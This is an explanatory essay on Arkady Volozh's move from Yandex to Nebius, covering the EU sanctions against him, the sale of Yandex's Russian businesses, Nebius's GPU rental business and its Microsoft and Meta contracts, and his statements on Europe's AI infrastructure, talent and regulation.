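# Arkady Volozh on Europe's place in the AI race and technological sovereignty

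## Arkady Volozh, Nebius and the move to Amsterdam

Arkady Volozh, born in Soviet Kazakhstan in 1964, co-founded Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Since July 2024 he has led Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power, or compute, for artificial intelligence. Nebius is one of Europe's largest neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. In October 2025 Nebius had a market value of about $23.5 billion, compared with $18.8 billion for Yandex, according to Oninvest's *The Secret of Nebius*.

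Volozh therefore speaks about Europe as someone who has already built one large technology company and is now buying chips and electricity for a second. He also has a commercial interest in technological sovereignty, which is the ability of a country or region to run the technology it relies on without another power being able to cut it off. A European company that rents out compute stands to gain when governments worry about this. The same worry has also caused Volozh difficulty. At Yandex he had to satisfy a Russian government that did not want foreigners to control the country's main search engine, and in 2022 the European Union put him under sanctions.

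### A Russian business with a Dutch parent

Volozh studied applied mathematics in Moscow and in 1989 started CompTek, a distributor of network equipment. In the 1990s he and a school friend, Ilya Segalovich, worked on the search algorithm that grew into Yandex, as Normanton (2022) recounts in *EU keeps market guessing with designation of Arkady Volozh*. Yandex turned down a $130 million offer from Google in 2003. In 2011 it raised $1.3 billion on the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and it later ran taxis, online shops, a cloud service and self-driving cars.

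Volozh was chief executive of Yandex until June 2022, but Kasyanchuk writes in *Yandex founder's $20 billion comeback* that he stepped back from operational management in 2014 and had more or less stopped visiting Russia by about 2019. So although he is usually said to have run Yandex for about 25 years, he did not manage it day to day for the last eight. He was still head of the company throughout the period his critics complain about.

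The Dutch connection long predates the war. In 2007 a Dutch public company, Yandex N.V., became the group's parent. Investors bought shares in the parent, which owned the businesses in Russia. In *Arkady Volozh's Second Act*, a profile for The Moscow Times (Benson, 2025), former board member Esther Dyson said one reason for the arrangement was that having to answer to a foreign regulator helped Yandex resist some of the Kremlin's demands.

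It did not keep the Kremlin out altogether. In 2019 a draft Russian law proposed to cap foreign ownership of important technology companies at 20%, when foreigners held most of Yandex. Yandex responded by setting up a Public Interest Foundation, made up mostly of people from universities, non-governmental organisations and its own management. The foundation received two of the twelve board seats and a veto over matters such as a change of control, the transfer of Russian users' data and the sale of intellectual property. Shareholders were relieved. According to Normanton, 99% of those voting approved the change, and the share price rose 12% on the announcement.

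### The sanctions and the dispute over Yandex

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares the same month. On 3 June the EU added Volozh to its sanctions list. The European Union (2022) set out its grounds in its Official Journal:

- The state-owned banks Sberbank and VTB were shareholders and investors in Yandex.
- Through the foundation of 2019, the Russian government could veto a defined list of decisions.
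- Yandex promoted state media and state narratives in its search results, and it demoted or removed content critical of the Kremlin, including content about the war.
- Volozh was a leading businessman in a sector that gave the Russian government substantial revenue.

The EU concluded from this that he supported the Russian government "materially or financially" and was responsible for supporting actions that undermined Ukraine. The point about revenue would apply to the head of almost any large Russian company, but the points about the veto and the treatment of news are specific to Volozh.

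He resigned the same day. In Yandex's *Form 6-K* (2022), a filing with the US securities regulator, he called the decision "misguided and ultimately counterproductive". His family trust held shares with 45.3% of the votes but only 8.6% of the economic interest. He promised not to tell the trustee how to vote while the sanctions lasted, and the trust would instead follow the board's recommendations. Yandex insisted that he was not a controlling shareholder and that the sanctions on him therefore did not apply to the company. Journalists have often been less careful about this distinction, and The Bell, an independent Russian business outlet, later called the holding a controlling stake.

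Volozh had defenders, including Yandex's board, which called the decision "wholly unjust". Normanton added that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had earlier questioned Volozh's place on an American list of oligarchs, and that Yandex had reportedly refused in 2019 to give the security service the encryption keys to its email. Normanton also noted that Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, had complained about how much anti-government content Yandex promoted. Russian law also required Yandex's news service to take its headlines from officially registered outlets, which had to call the war a "special operation" after the invasion.

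That last point explains much about the news page, but less about the EU's other charge, that Yandex demoted and removed critical material in search. Yandex sold the news service to VK, a Kremlin-friendly technology company, in the first months of the war.

Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, criticizes the company's conduct well before the invasion. He told Benson that in 2010 the office of Mikhail Mishustin, then Russia's newly appointed chief tax official and later prime minister, called to ask Yandex to remove unflattering results about Mishustin. The request reached the senior leadership, who decided to alter the results. Volozh took no direct part in those discussions, according to Gershenzon, who nevertheless regards the episode as typical of the concessions Yandex made under him. To keep working in Russia, Gershenzon said, the company had to keep powerful officials "at least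 okay with what we're doing".

This is one former employee's account, and it does not tie Volozh to the particular decision. But it describes a phone call, not a legal duty, so the defence based on media law does not answer it. Gershenzon has since praised Volozh as a "brilliant, charismatic leader" and said he was glad that he no longer works in Russia. He also implicitly criticised him, arguing that Nebius proves "there were no obstacles before the war to make something like this" without the compromises.

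Volozh's public comments on the Russian state have changed. In 2017, when Wired asked him about the authorities, he said he had no friction with the state, just as he had none with the weather. He did not publicly condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine for 18 months after it began. On 10 August 2023 he issued a statement, which Mironenko printed in full in *Yandex founder Arkady Volozh condemns "barbaric Russian invasion of Ukraine"*. "Russia's invasion of Ukraine is barbaric, and I am categorically against it," Volozh wrote, and he accepted a share of responsibility for Russia's actions.

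Volozh wrote that Yandex's founders had hoped to help build an open Russia, that pressure on the company grew, and that they had done their best. He then asked whether they had always found the right balance, and replied, "In hindsight, I understand some things could have been done differently." He did not say which things, and he did not mention the news service or the search results.

The timing of Volozh's statement drew suspicion. Days earlier, journalists had noticed that his website described him as an Israeli businessman born in Kazakhstan and barely mentioned Russia. The Bell's *Volozh against the war* also listed practical motives, as he was under sanctions and the deal to separate Yandex's foreign businesses seemed close to collapse. Two of the outlet's sources disputed that he had acted on impulse. One said that he had wanted to speak dozens of times, but each time a statement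 could have harmed something. Volozh said he had stayed quiet because he was helping engineers leave Russia, which required discretion.

His lawyers asked the EU for sanctions relief that same August, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024), and on 13 March 2024 the EU published its decision to remove him from the sanctions list. The Bell attributes the removal to his condemnation of the war and his break with Russia. The published document gave no reasons, as Interfax noted in *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*. The decision freed him to run a company again, but the EU did not state in it that the 2022 grounds for sanctioning him were wrong.

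### How the sale turned Yandex N.V. into Nebius

On 4 February 2024 Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent, signed a contract to sell all its businesses in Russia and some in other markets to a group of Russian buyers, at a valuation of about $5.4 billion. It completed the sale in stages and gave up its last 28% or so in July. The buyers paid a total of $2.8 billion in cash and returned 162.5 million of Yandex N.V.'s own shares, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. The company received the money, though some accounts, including Oninvest's, treat the price as Volozh's personal proceeds.

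The price was low for a company once worth as much as $30 billion, and the Russian government made a discount of 50% a condition of such exits. Even so, Reuters' *Former Yandex chief Volozh returns with AI infrastructure venture after Russia split* called the sale the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion. The businesses sold had accounted for more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees. The parent company stayed in the Netherlands and took the name Nebius Group. The "move to Amsterdam" mostly meant that the Dutch parent gave up its Russian business, and engineers who had left Russia gathered at what remained of the group.

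Nebius (2024) described the remainder in an overview on 16 July, the day of its launch:

- A data centre at Mäntsälä, about an hour north of Helsinki, with a supercomputer that ranked among the twenty most powerful in the world.
- About $2.5 billion in cash and no debt, although the company intended to return a substantial part of the sale proceeds to shareholders.
- Three smaller businesses: Toloka, which prepares data for training AI models; TripleTen, which retrains people for technology jobs; and Avride, which develops self-driving cars and delivery robots.
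- A minority stake in ClickHouse, a database company that had grown up inside Yandex.

About 1,300 employees stayed too, and the company counted more than 1,000 of them as AI engineers. Volozh presented them in Nebius' launch statement as an answer to Europe's shortage of talent, but the number covers the whole group, including robots and self-driving cars. The Bell reported that 400 engineers from Yandex had joined the cloud business itself, and that the figure of more than 1,000 counted all the Yandex employees who had followed Volozh abroad. Toloka, one of the smaller businesses, has since taken outside investment, including from Jeff Bezos's fund, and Nebius' *The AI cloud company*, its current description of itself, lists only Avride and TripleTen under its other businesses.

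### A headquarters in Amsterdam, shares in New York

Nebius's registered office is on Schiphol Boulevard, beside Amsterdam's airport. In 2024 the company said its headquarters and main research and development site were in Amsterdam, along with the core of its cloud team and Toloka's top managers. Andrey Korolenko and Danila Shtan, who built much of Yandex's cloud and AI infrastructure, run the Amsterdam operations.

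According to *They fled Russia to make a perfect restart*, an August 2025 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, a significant part of Nebius's management, including Volozh, is based in Tel Aviv rather than Amsterdam, and the chief operating officer, Ophir Nave, heads the Israeli branch. A separate executive runs the American business.

Globes reports that Nebius also planned to set up a main office in Italy by buying a local firm, but dropped the idea when Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni refused work visas for its staff. Some employees had already reached Milan and Rome. They moved to Amsterdam after the Dutch government approved their visas, following what the newspaper calls determined negotiations. The others settled in Israel.

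Nebius shares trade on Nasdaq and on no European exchange. Yandex N.V. completed its withdrawal from the Moscow Exchange on 10 July 2024, and trading in New York resumed that October after a break of more than two and a half years. The company said it kept the listing for long-term access to capital, and it needs a lot of capital because it buys chips by the thousand. Volozh's family trust held 13.1% of Nebius in January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Billionaire Volozh’s Wealth Jumps After Breakup With Russia* (2025). The American chipmaker Nvidia held 9.3% by July 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026).

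### What Nebius sells

A start-up training an AI model may need hundreds or thousands of GPUs, wired together to work on one task, for only a few weeks. Buying them would tie up a lot of money, and the start-up would still need a building, electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. Nebius buys GPUs, mostly Nvidia's, installs them in data centres it owns or in space leased from other operators, and rents them out. It had about 30,000 GPUs in operation by the end of March 2025, according to Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report for 2024.

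Customers can pay for GPUs as they use them or reserve capacity in advance. Those who only want to use an existing model do not have to rent them. Through a service that Nebius launched in October 2024 as AI Studio, they could send requests to freely available models, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, and pay by the token, a short fragment of text that the model reads or writes.

The simplest product in this market is bare metal, where the supplier provides the machines and the customer runs its own software on them. Nebius calls itself "full stack", meaning that it controls several layers. It designs its own servers and racks, has them manufactured, and writes the cloud software that distributes work among the chips and handles failures.

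Nebius says its servers tolerate air at up to 40°C, compared with the industry's standard limit of 27°C, so ordinary air cooling is enough for the current generation of chips. At its launch, the company estimated that owning and running a GPU cost it 20–25% less than it cost an average provider. It was seeking investors at the time, but the mechanism is plausible because less cooling uses less electricity and designing servers in-house avoids paying an outside brand's margin.

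Nebius names other specialists as its main rivals, above all the American companies CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. It also competes with the hyperscalers, which rent out GPUs alongside hundreds of other services. In spring 2025 most of its customers were independent developers and young AI companies. Later that year it signed far larger contracts with Meta and with Microsoft, one of the hyperscalers it competes with.

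## What Volozh says Europe needs: computing infrastructure and engineers

Volozh made most of his case about Europe in a single week. On 16 July 2024, the day Nebius launched, the company published a statement from him, and he also spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times, The Bell and a few other outlets. He was introducing a company to customers and investors, and he never set out a programme for Europe. But the remarks do fit together into an argument, nearly all of it in Nebius's launch statement:

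1. AI cannot deliver on its promise without much more AI infrastructure, meaning data centres, electricity, chips, and the networks and software that connect them. Volozh called the current "deficit" a challenge for the entire industry.
2. This infrastructure is as basic as transport once was: "This is something foundational, like the railways in the industrial revolution."
3. "Europe's challenge in the global AI race is competing for talent."
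4. Nebius already has the talent, in engineers who have worked together for years.
5. Nebius can therefore become "the leading AI infrastructure player in Europe".

Only the remark about talent describes a problem specific to Europe. The infrastructure shortage was worldwide, and the conclusion is about one company's prospects. Volozh asked nothing of European governments in the statement. He told Reuters that he hoped Nebius would become one of the largest AI infrastructure companies in the world, "certainly in Europe".

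### The shortage of infrastructure

Volozh cited his own company's orders as evidence of the shortage. He told Reuters that "it's a supply market now" and that customers were reserving new capacity months ahead. He told The Bell that everybody was short of data centres and electricity, and that start-ups struggled to buy what they needed from Microsoft or Amazon. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2025, he estimated that the big model developers kept about half of all AI chips for their own use, hyperscalers rented out another 10–20%, and alternative suppliers such as Nebius had the remaining 30–40%. He said that "the giants can barely serve their own needs."

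Later evidence mostly supports Volozh's claim, though a company that sells compute would make it in almost any market. Roman Chernin, Nebius's co-founder and chief business officer, said in a June 2026 podcast interview that Nebius had raised its prices a couple of months earlier and was still under pressure to find enough capacity. An edited version of the interview appears in The Transcript Desk's *Nebius Co-Founder on AI Infrastructure Bubbles*.

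Chernin also recalled early 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap model made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips. Nebius's shares fell 40% in a week. He said the company probably made more sales that week than in any week before, because cheaper models made more products worth running.

Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (November 2026) reported that Nebius's quarterly revenue had grown by 571%. More than two years after Volozh's first statement, the company still could not build data centres fast enough. In the McKinsey presentation *Sovereign AI*, Schaubroeck (2026) expected worldwide demand for data centres to rise from 82 GW in 2025 to about 220 GW in 2030, with AI accounting for some 70% of capacity. The lowest of the three scenarios was about 170 GW.

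The unmet demand that Nebius first found was largely American, though. About 80% of its clients were in Silicon Valley, according to The Innovator's *Yandex Founder Launches Global AI Infrastructure Company*, while the one data centre it owned was in Finland. Volozh did say at the launch that Nebius was already working with the best-known AI start-ups in France and Germany, according to The Moscow Times' *Rebranded Yandex Launches AI Venture in Europe After Russia Exit* (2024).

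### How far the railway comparison goes

Like railways, data centres cost a great deal to build before they earn anything, and many other industries come to depend on them. But a railway had to run where the factories and passengers were, whereas a developer can train a model on machines a thousand kilometres away. Nebius's plans relied on this. Volozh wanted large sites for training models mostly in Northern Europe, where electricity is cheap and low-carbon, and smaller data centres around the world, close to the clients who needed to run models.

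A European start-up can use compute located in America or rent it in Europe from an American company. Schaubroeck notes that hyperscalers still dominate the hosting of AI in Europe. In July 2024 Volozh was talking about a general shortage of compute, which is a different problem from a shortage of European-owned compute.

Track also lasts for decades, while chips stay competitive for much less time, so a region that wants computing infrastructure has to keep buying new chips. Nebius announced a Paris cluster with Nvidia's H200 chips in September 2024, planned to offer the next generation, Blackwell, in 2025, and intended to offer the one after that, Vera Rubin, in 2026.

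Volozh stated a European purpose most plainly when he called the Paris cluster "the next step in our plan to expand Europe's AI capacity", as quoted by Kozlov (2024) in *Nebius enters European AI infrastructure race with multi-billion-dollar investment plan*. In the same sentence, he said he was developing Nebius into a leading global company. The cluster was part of a plan to invest more than $1 billion in Europe by the middle of 2025.

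In July 2024 Nebius planned to build its new sites primarily in Europe, but by January 2025 Volozh was telling The Innovator that it would build them "primarily in the U.S."

He may have explained why that same month at the DLD conference in Munich, where The Innovator's editor, Jennifer Schenker, interviewed him on stage. In *Nebius ($NBIS)*, Jonathan, a member of an investors' forum, summarised an interview that was probably this one. According to Jonathan, Volozh said that Nebius had meant to be a European AI company but found that the vast majority of its clients were in the United States. Volozh said it would keep building in Europe but would build more in America, where it was also hiring most of its new sales staff. This is one listener's paraphrase rather than a quotation, but it fits both the client figures and what Volozh told The Innovator.

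### Competing for talent

Volozh did not say whom Europe was competing with for engineers, but he presumably meant American technology companies. In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*, Pärson (2026) sees competition from these companies as the problem. He estimates Europe's AI workforce at about 325,000 people and argues that many of the best work for American employers without leaving Europe, at Google in London, Meta in Paris or Microsoft's engineering centres. He says those companies can pay two to three times the market rate and offer shares that staff can easily sell. Pärson is a venture investor whose firm may profit from the policies he recommends, so his pay figure deserves some caution.

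If he is broadly right, Europe trains plenty of AI engineers and then fails to employ them in its own companies. Volozh's remark is compatible with this, but his answer was to move people from Russia. Some of the thousand engineers went to Israel, and even if all of them had settled in Europe, they would have added about 0.3% to a workforce of 325,000.

His count of engineers has also varied, falling from over 1,000 at the launch to "more than 850" in January 2025. By December 2025 the figure was again above 1,000, and most of the engineers had come from Yandex, according to Benson.

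Europe also cannot repeat the transfer, which depended on a war that made many Russian engineers want to leave and an employer with the money and foreign offices to move them. One Nebius employee told Benson, "I'm thankful to it for moving me" out of Russia. A start-up in Lyon cannot earn that kind of loyalty from a graduate choosing between it and Google. Other governments could copy only the visas, which brought the Netherlands engineers whom Italy had turned away.

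Nebius may even make hiring harder for other European employers. It needs the same people they do, and because its shares trade on Nasdaq, it can offer one of the advantages that Pärson attributes to the American companies.

The talent argument is much stronger as a claim about Nebius itself. Few groups have built a large cloud service from scratch, and several hundred people who have done it together are more valuable to a new company than the same number hired one at a time. Accel's *Nebius's Arkady Volozh on What it Takes to Build Infrastructure*, a podcast from one of Nebius's investors, has a segment on why Volozh starts with the team and not the product. The later contracts with Microsoft and Meta suggest that demanding customers rate the engineers highly. That supports Volozh's conclusion that Nebius could become a leading supplier, but it doesn't solve Europe's hiring problem.

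Nebius has since announced that its education arm, Nebius Academy, offers courses in Britain and is building partnerships with universities there. It also said the academy was exploring similar partnerships around Lappeenranta, the Finnish city where Nebius is building its largest European data centre. Nebius published no student numbers or budget in either announcement.

In City of Lappeenranta's *Exceptional data center investment in Lappeenranta* (2026), the head of the local LUT University expects the universities to supply the site with experts and to get internships, thesis projects and jobs in return. The site should provide about 100 permanent positions, few for a project worth billions of euros. A data centre brings its region electricity demand, rent and some skilled work, but most of the engineers who write its software can work anywhere.

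Volozh himself also seems to put less emphasis on talent than before. After the large Meta contract of March 2026, he named "four Cs" as the main bottlenecks in AI: capacity, capital, chips and customers. He had not described customers as scarce in 2024. The list comes from a short summary, Briefly's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh explains why his blockbuster Meta deal isn't the endgame*, and concerns the whole industry, so he may still think Europe is short of engineers.

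### Chernin's case for the builders

Chernin begins with customers. In the podcast interview, dated 8 June by 20VC's *Nebius Co-Founder on AI Infrastructure Bubbles* (2026), the host asked how important it was for nations to have their own AI models. Chernin replied that enough capability should be available locally, in Europe as elsewhere. But he thought the debate about sovereign AI (models, data and compute controlled by the country or region that uses them) had been "too focused on megawatts and power rather than on the builder layer".

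He used "builders" to mean companies that make models and products. He named Lovable, a Swedish company whose software writes apps; Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models; and Mistral, a French developer of language models. He argued that builders create demand for compute and that Nebius and companies like it will build capacity wherever there is demand ("The megawatts will come"). A region with enough builders, he said, will in time be able to make good models of its own.

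In 2024, Volozh started instead with scarce infrastructure, which his company would supply. Both men considered skilled people central, but Volozh praised the engineers who build data centres and cloud software, while Chernin was more worried about the people who use them. He even called infrastructure "the easier part" and the founders of product companies the heroes of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the railway comparison, in which infrastructure comes first and everything else follows.

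Revolut, a London-based financial technology company, is a good example of what Chernin means. He said that when it first came to Nebius, it was spending about 99% of its budget for running AI on closed models, mainly OpenAI's. Some of its ideas were unprofitable at those prices, so it began moving to open models that it could adapt. By June 2026, according to Nebius (2026), Revolut was using Nebius's service to detect financial crime and handle more than a million customer support requests a month, so a European product had created demand for a European supplier.

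The argument has a gap, however, because Chernin himself said that most customers are not locked into one location and that Nebius can move their work to wherever it has capacity. A successful French start-up may therefore fill a data centre in Missouri, just as Californian start-ups filled the one in Finland. More European builders would mean more business for Nebius, but they would bring compute to Europe only where something ties the work to a place, such as rules on where data may be kept or the need for a fast response.

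The day after the interview, Nebius announced the Physical AI Living Lab, a small programme that gives British and European robotics start-ups six months of access to the company's cloud and Nvidia's development tools (Nebius, 2026).

### What Volozh said about Britain and Finland

Volozh's recent statements are closer to Chernin's position than to his own launch statement. When Nebius announced its first British cluster in June 2025, he said a presence in Britain would bring the company closer to start-ups, researchers and business leaders (Nebius, 2025). On 8 June 2026, the day of Chernin's interview, Nebius announced a further £1.7 billion for three more British deployments. Volozh described Britain as a place where start-ups, large companies and the public sector were building and adopting AI at the same time. "The work is happening here and the demand is here," he said, adding that Nebius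 was there "for the long run".

Volozh spoke only of work and demand, but others on the same occasion came closer to a sovereignty argument. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the chance for companies to train and run advanced systems "here at home", and Nebius's press office wrote of adding domestic compute. One of the customers in the announcement, the brain-disease company Prima Mente, has support from the UK Sovereign AI Fund, and its founder said training its models required "sustained, local infrastructure".

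When Nebius announced its site in Lappeenranta, Finland, on 31 March 2026, it quoted Volozh calling the site "a significant addition to our global AI infrastructure build-out" that would help the company reach its capacity goals. He did not mention European customers or European independence. But Mikko Toivanen of Polarnode, the Finnish developer building the site, said it would support European data sovereignty, according to Reuters' *Nebius furthers European expansion with $10 billion AI data centre in Finland* (2026).

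Nebius told Reuters that Lappeenranta had offered land quickly, along with enough grid capacity, and that Nebius would not reserve the site for any one client. Volozh could have made the sovereignty argument in both countries, but in each he gave a commercial reason instead, though two or three sentences in a press release are weak evidence of what he believes.

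## Volozh on American and Chinese competition and on European regulation

Volozh came closest to discussing an AI race between countries in January 2025. The Innovator suggested that governments had begun to view AI compute, including advanced chips, as "a geostrategic resource", and asked him about the global race and Nebius's part in it. He answered by estimating how the world's AI chips were divided among model developers, hyperscalers and alternative suppliers.

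### Giants and independents

In this answer, Volozh described the race as one between companies, naming OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta as the developers hurrying to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He did not remark that all four are American, and he did not mention Chinese developers or European ones such as Mistral. His only reference to geography was that Nebius was one of the largest alternative suppliers "outside the U.S."

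Volozh gave no source for the shares, and they depend on how one sorts the companies. Microsoft and Google both build models and rent out compute. He listed them as model developers and gave Amazon and Oracle as examples of hyperscalers. If his estimate of 10–20% for hyperscalers left out the compute that Microsoft and Google rent to others, it was too low.

Volozh said of the alternative that Nebius offers, "We are giving customers freedom of choice." Freedom of choice is a different benefit from technological sovereignty. A French company that can rent from Amazon, CoreWeave or Lambda has plenty of choice, but all three are American, so the US government could in principle cut it off from all of them. An American neocloud could make the same argument as Volozh, since it doesn't depend on Nebius having its headquarters in the Netherlands.

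Volozh had made a similar argument at the launch in July 2024. Reuters reported then that big companies used Nvidia's chips to build their own models, while Nebius offered a platform to smaller companies. A start-up that rents compute from Google may be paying a competitor. Nebius has no leading model of its own, so it can present itself as a more neutral supplier.

Nebius' neutrality does not guarantee start-ups any chips, because when compute is scarce they may be bidding against Meta. On the company's November 2025 results call, chief revenue officer Marc Boroditsky said that Nebius would divide capacity between start-ups, large companies and technology giants according to the economics of each deal, and that he had had to learn to turn customers away (*NBIS Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

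### Renting to the giants to pay for a rival cloud

Nebius has signed three very large contracts with two of the companies that Volozh described as giants:

- In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement* gives the value as $17.4 billion until 2031, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes additional services or capacity.
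- In November 2025 Nebius (2025) announced a contract with Meta worth about $3 billion over five years. Volozh told investors that only a lack of capacity had kept it from being larger.
- In March 2026 Nebius (2026) announced a second five-year contract with Meta, worth up to $27 billion. Meta will pay $12 billion for dedicated capacity from early 2027. It also committed to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in other Nebius clusters, though Nebius intends to sell that capacity to other customers first and leave Meta the remainder.

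The contracts are worth up to $49.4 billion. For comparison, Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026).

Volozh wants the contracts partly because they can help Nebius borrow on better terms. A bank that lends to a young company charges for the risk that the company will fail. If Nebius secures the loan against payments that Microsoft has contracted to make, the bank can rely on Microsoft's finances, as long as Nebius delivers. When it announced the Microsoft contract, Nebius (2025) said it expected to borrow this way, on terms "enhanced by the credit quality of the counterparty".

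Nebius can build capacity for start-ups it has not yet signed because, under their second contract, Meta has promised to take up to $15 billion of whatever the start-ups leave. In May 2026 Volozh told investors that the contract was formally worth $27 billion, "but in fact, it's worth a lot more for us". He said it could help Nebius raise billions of dollars for its own cloud at rates the company might not otherwise get (MarketBeat, *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

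Other customers help with the financing too. Nebius took in $2.3 billion in cash from its operations in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of only $399 million, mainly because customers paid in advance.

Volozh explained in November 2025 how he tries to avoid building too much. Securing land and electricity accounts for about 1% of the total cost, the building and its electrical and cooling equipment for another 18–20%, and the GPUs for the remaining 80%. So Nebius secures as many sites as it can, builds as much as its capital allows, and buys GPUs only for demand that is under contract or clearly visible. At the time, it aimed for 2.5 GW of contracted power in 2026 but planned to have no more than 1 GW connected by the end of that year.

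Volozh was most direct about the strategy at a Morgan Stanley investor conference in March 2026, less than two weeks before the second Meta contract. Microsoft and Meta were then taking roughly half of Nebius's capacity, nearly all of it as bare metal. "Our main business model is not there," he said, according to New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts*. He said Nebius would use the two companies' "resources, cash, credit ratings and other things" to build its own cloud for start-ups and large companies.

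Volozh also expects the giants to leave. They know how to build data centres and already have their own software, so he thinks they will do the work themselves in several years. "They just cannot cope with the speed now," he said, in a passage that the forum member Jonathan posted in *Nebius presents at the Morgan Stanley conference*. Volozh added that he and his colleagues understood how such companies think because they "used to be on their side", presumably at Yandex.

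His reasoning is plausible, but "temporary" may last a long time. The Microsoft contract runs until 2031, and the five-year Meta contract also extends into the 2030s. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) linked Meta's spending to its effort to compete with the leading models, which could last or end quickly. If the giants leave on Volozh's schedule, Nebius will need enough other customers to use the capacity they give up, and many of the chips will be old by then.

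There are signs that the other customers are coming. According to a report carried by Euronext in August 2026, Nebius had signed four AI cloud deals averaging more than $1 billion each, and its AI cloud revenue had risen nearly sixfold in a year. Deals of that size still don't amount to the broad base of start-ups and ordinary companies that Volozh describes as his main market.

In a June 2026 interview, Chernin explained why that base matters. The Chinese journalist 张, who summarised the interview in *AI云新贵”Nebius CEO：“四层架构”对抗巨头，“只有不断移动才能生存*, wrote that the hyperscalers' capital spending is about eight times Nebius's. Chernin said that bare metal had perhaps a few dozen possible customers in the world, for whom a supplier could add little, while a managed cloud could serve hundreds or thousands of research teams. Thousands of companies might use Token Factory, Nebius's service for running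 open models, and tens of thousands of developers might use a planned service to which they would hand tasks.

Chernin saw consolidation as the greatest danger. If three to five companies ended up controlling everything, he said, Nebius could only supply them with physical infrastructure. Yet Volozh rents compute to Microsoft and Meta, which helps them grow, while Nebius's cloud depends on a market that companies like them have not taken over. He seems to accept this risk in order to grow quickly, and he no longer talks about Nebius only as an alternative. In May 2026 he told investors, "We're building an AI-native hyperscaler."

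### What he has said about China

Few of Volozh's remarks on China are known, and the clearest concern cars. In the January 2025 interview, The Innovator asked him about Avride, Nebius's self-driving business. He said Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, and Chinese developers had proved the technology was real. He predicted that the United States would ban Chinese autonomous cars. Since General Motors was also leaving the business, he said, "that leaves Waymo, Lyft and us".

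So he respected the Chinese companies' technology and expected American policy to remove them as competitors in one market. He did not say whether he thought the ban was justified, and inferring his view of Chinese AI from these comments would be a stretch. He also did not mention American export controls on chips in that interview, although the question about geostrategic resources gave him a chance to.

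Volozh appears to have made no public comment on DeepSeek. Chernin gave the account of Nebius's record sales during the DeepSeek scare. Nebius has offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers, which suggests that the company was willing to use Chinese open models in its business, but this doesn't show what its chief executive thinks of competition with China.

### Permits, the AI Act and other rules

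Volozh also appears to have made no public remark, in English, Russian or Dutch, on the AI Act (the EU's main law on artificial intelligence), European data protection or state aid. His silence is not evidence that he supports or opposes any of them.

On the November 2025 call, Volozh named permits, the supply chain and capital as the reasons Nebius could not build as fast as it could sell. He said, "The physical world cannot grow five or ten times a year." He was speaking about construction in general, at a time when Nebius was expanding in the United States, Britain, Finland and Israel, and he did not single out Europe or ask for looser rules.

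Nebius and its other executives have commented a little more, mostly on Britain. Asked about Britain on the same call, Tom Blackwell said the government was making "a big push" to support the AI industry, with reasonable success. In October 2026 Nebius welcomed changes to British rules on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival for a time after they leave, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius says struck deals with UK AI labs, welcomes non-compete changes* (2026). The changes could help Nebius hire experienced engineers, though it could also lose its own staff more easily. Britain is outside the EU, so neither comment is about EU regulation.

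As adopted in 2024, the AI Act places most of its duties on companies that develop AI models or that supply or use AI systems. It affects a business that rents out bare metal only lightly, and probably matters more to Nebius where it hosts or adapts models for customers. Several other EU laws reach the rental business more directly:

- The General Data Protection Regulation requires a cloud company that handles personal data for a customer to follow the customer's instructions and keep the data secure.
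- The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers move to a competitor.
- The NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for cloud and data centre companies.
- The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use.

The Data Act comes close to giving customers the freedom of choice that Volozh promises. Newer suppliers may benefit from the Act, since most of the customers they want already use Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

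Europeans more widely disagree about whether such rules hold the continent back. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the sovereignty the EU wants to protect. It also argued that strict rules would look like "bureaucratic overreach" unless Europe made a strategic effort to expand its AI industry. Nebius could clearly benefit from such an effort, but Volozh does not seem to have campaigned for one.

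### Whether compute is "nonpolitical"

In 2024 Volozh described basic infrastructure as "very much nonpolitical". The remark makes some sense given his history, since Yandex's handling of news and search results had helped put him under EU sanctions, and a company that rents out GPUs does not select news. If he meant that his new business would keep him out of disputes over what people may read, he was probably mostly right.

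Governments, though, also care about who owns the machines, where they are and who can switch them off. The Innovator had raised this with Volozh within months. By June 2026 the worry was the headline of a Euronews opinion piece, *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). That November a group of technology leaders asked the EU to give AI its own line in the 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *Европейские техлидеры призвали ЕС к срочным мерам для победы в гонке ИИ* (2026). The group included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the chief executives of ElevenLabs and Lovable.

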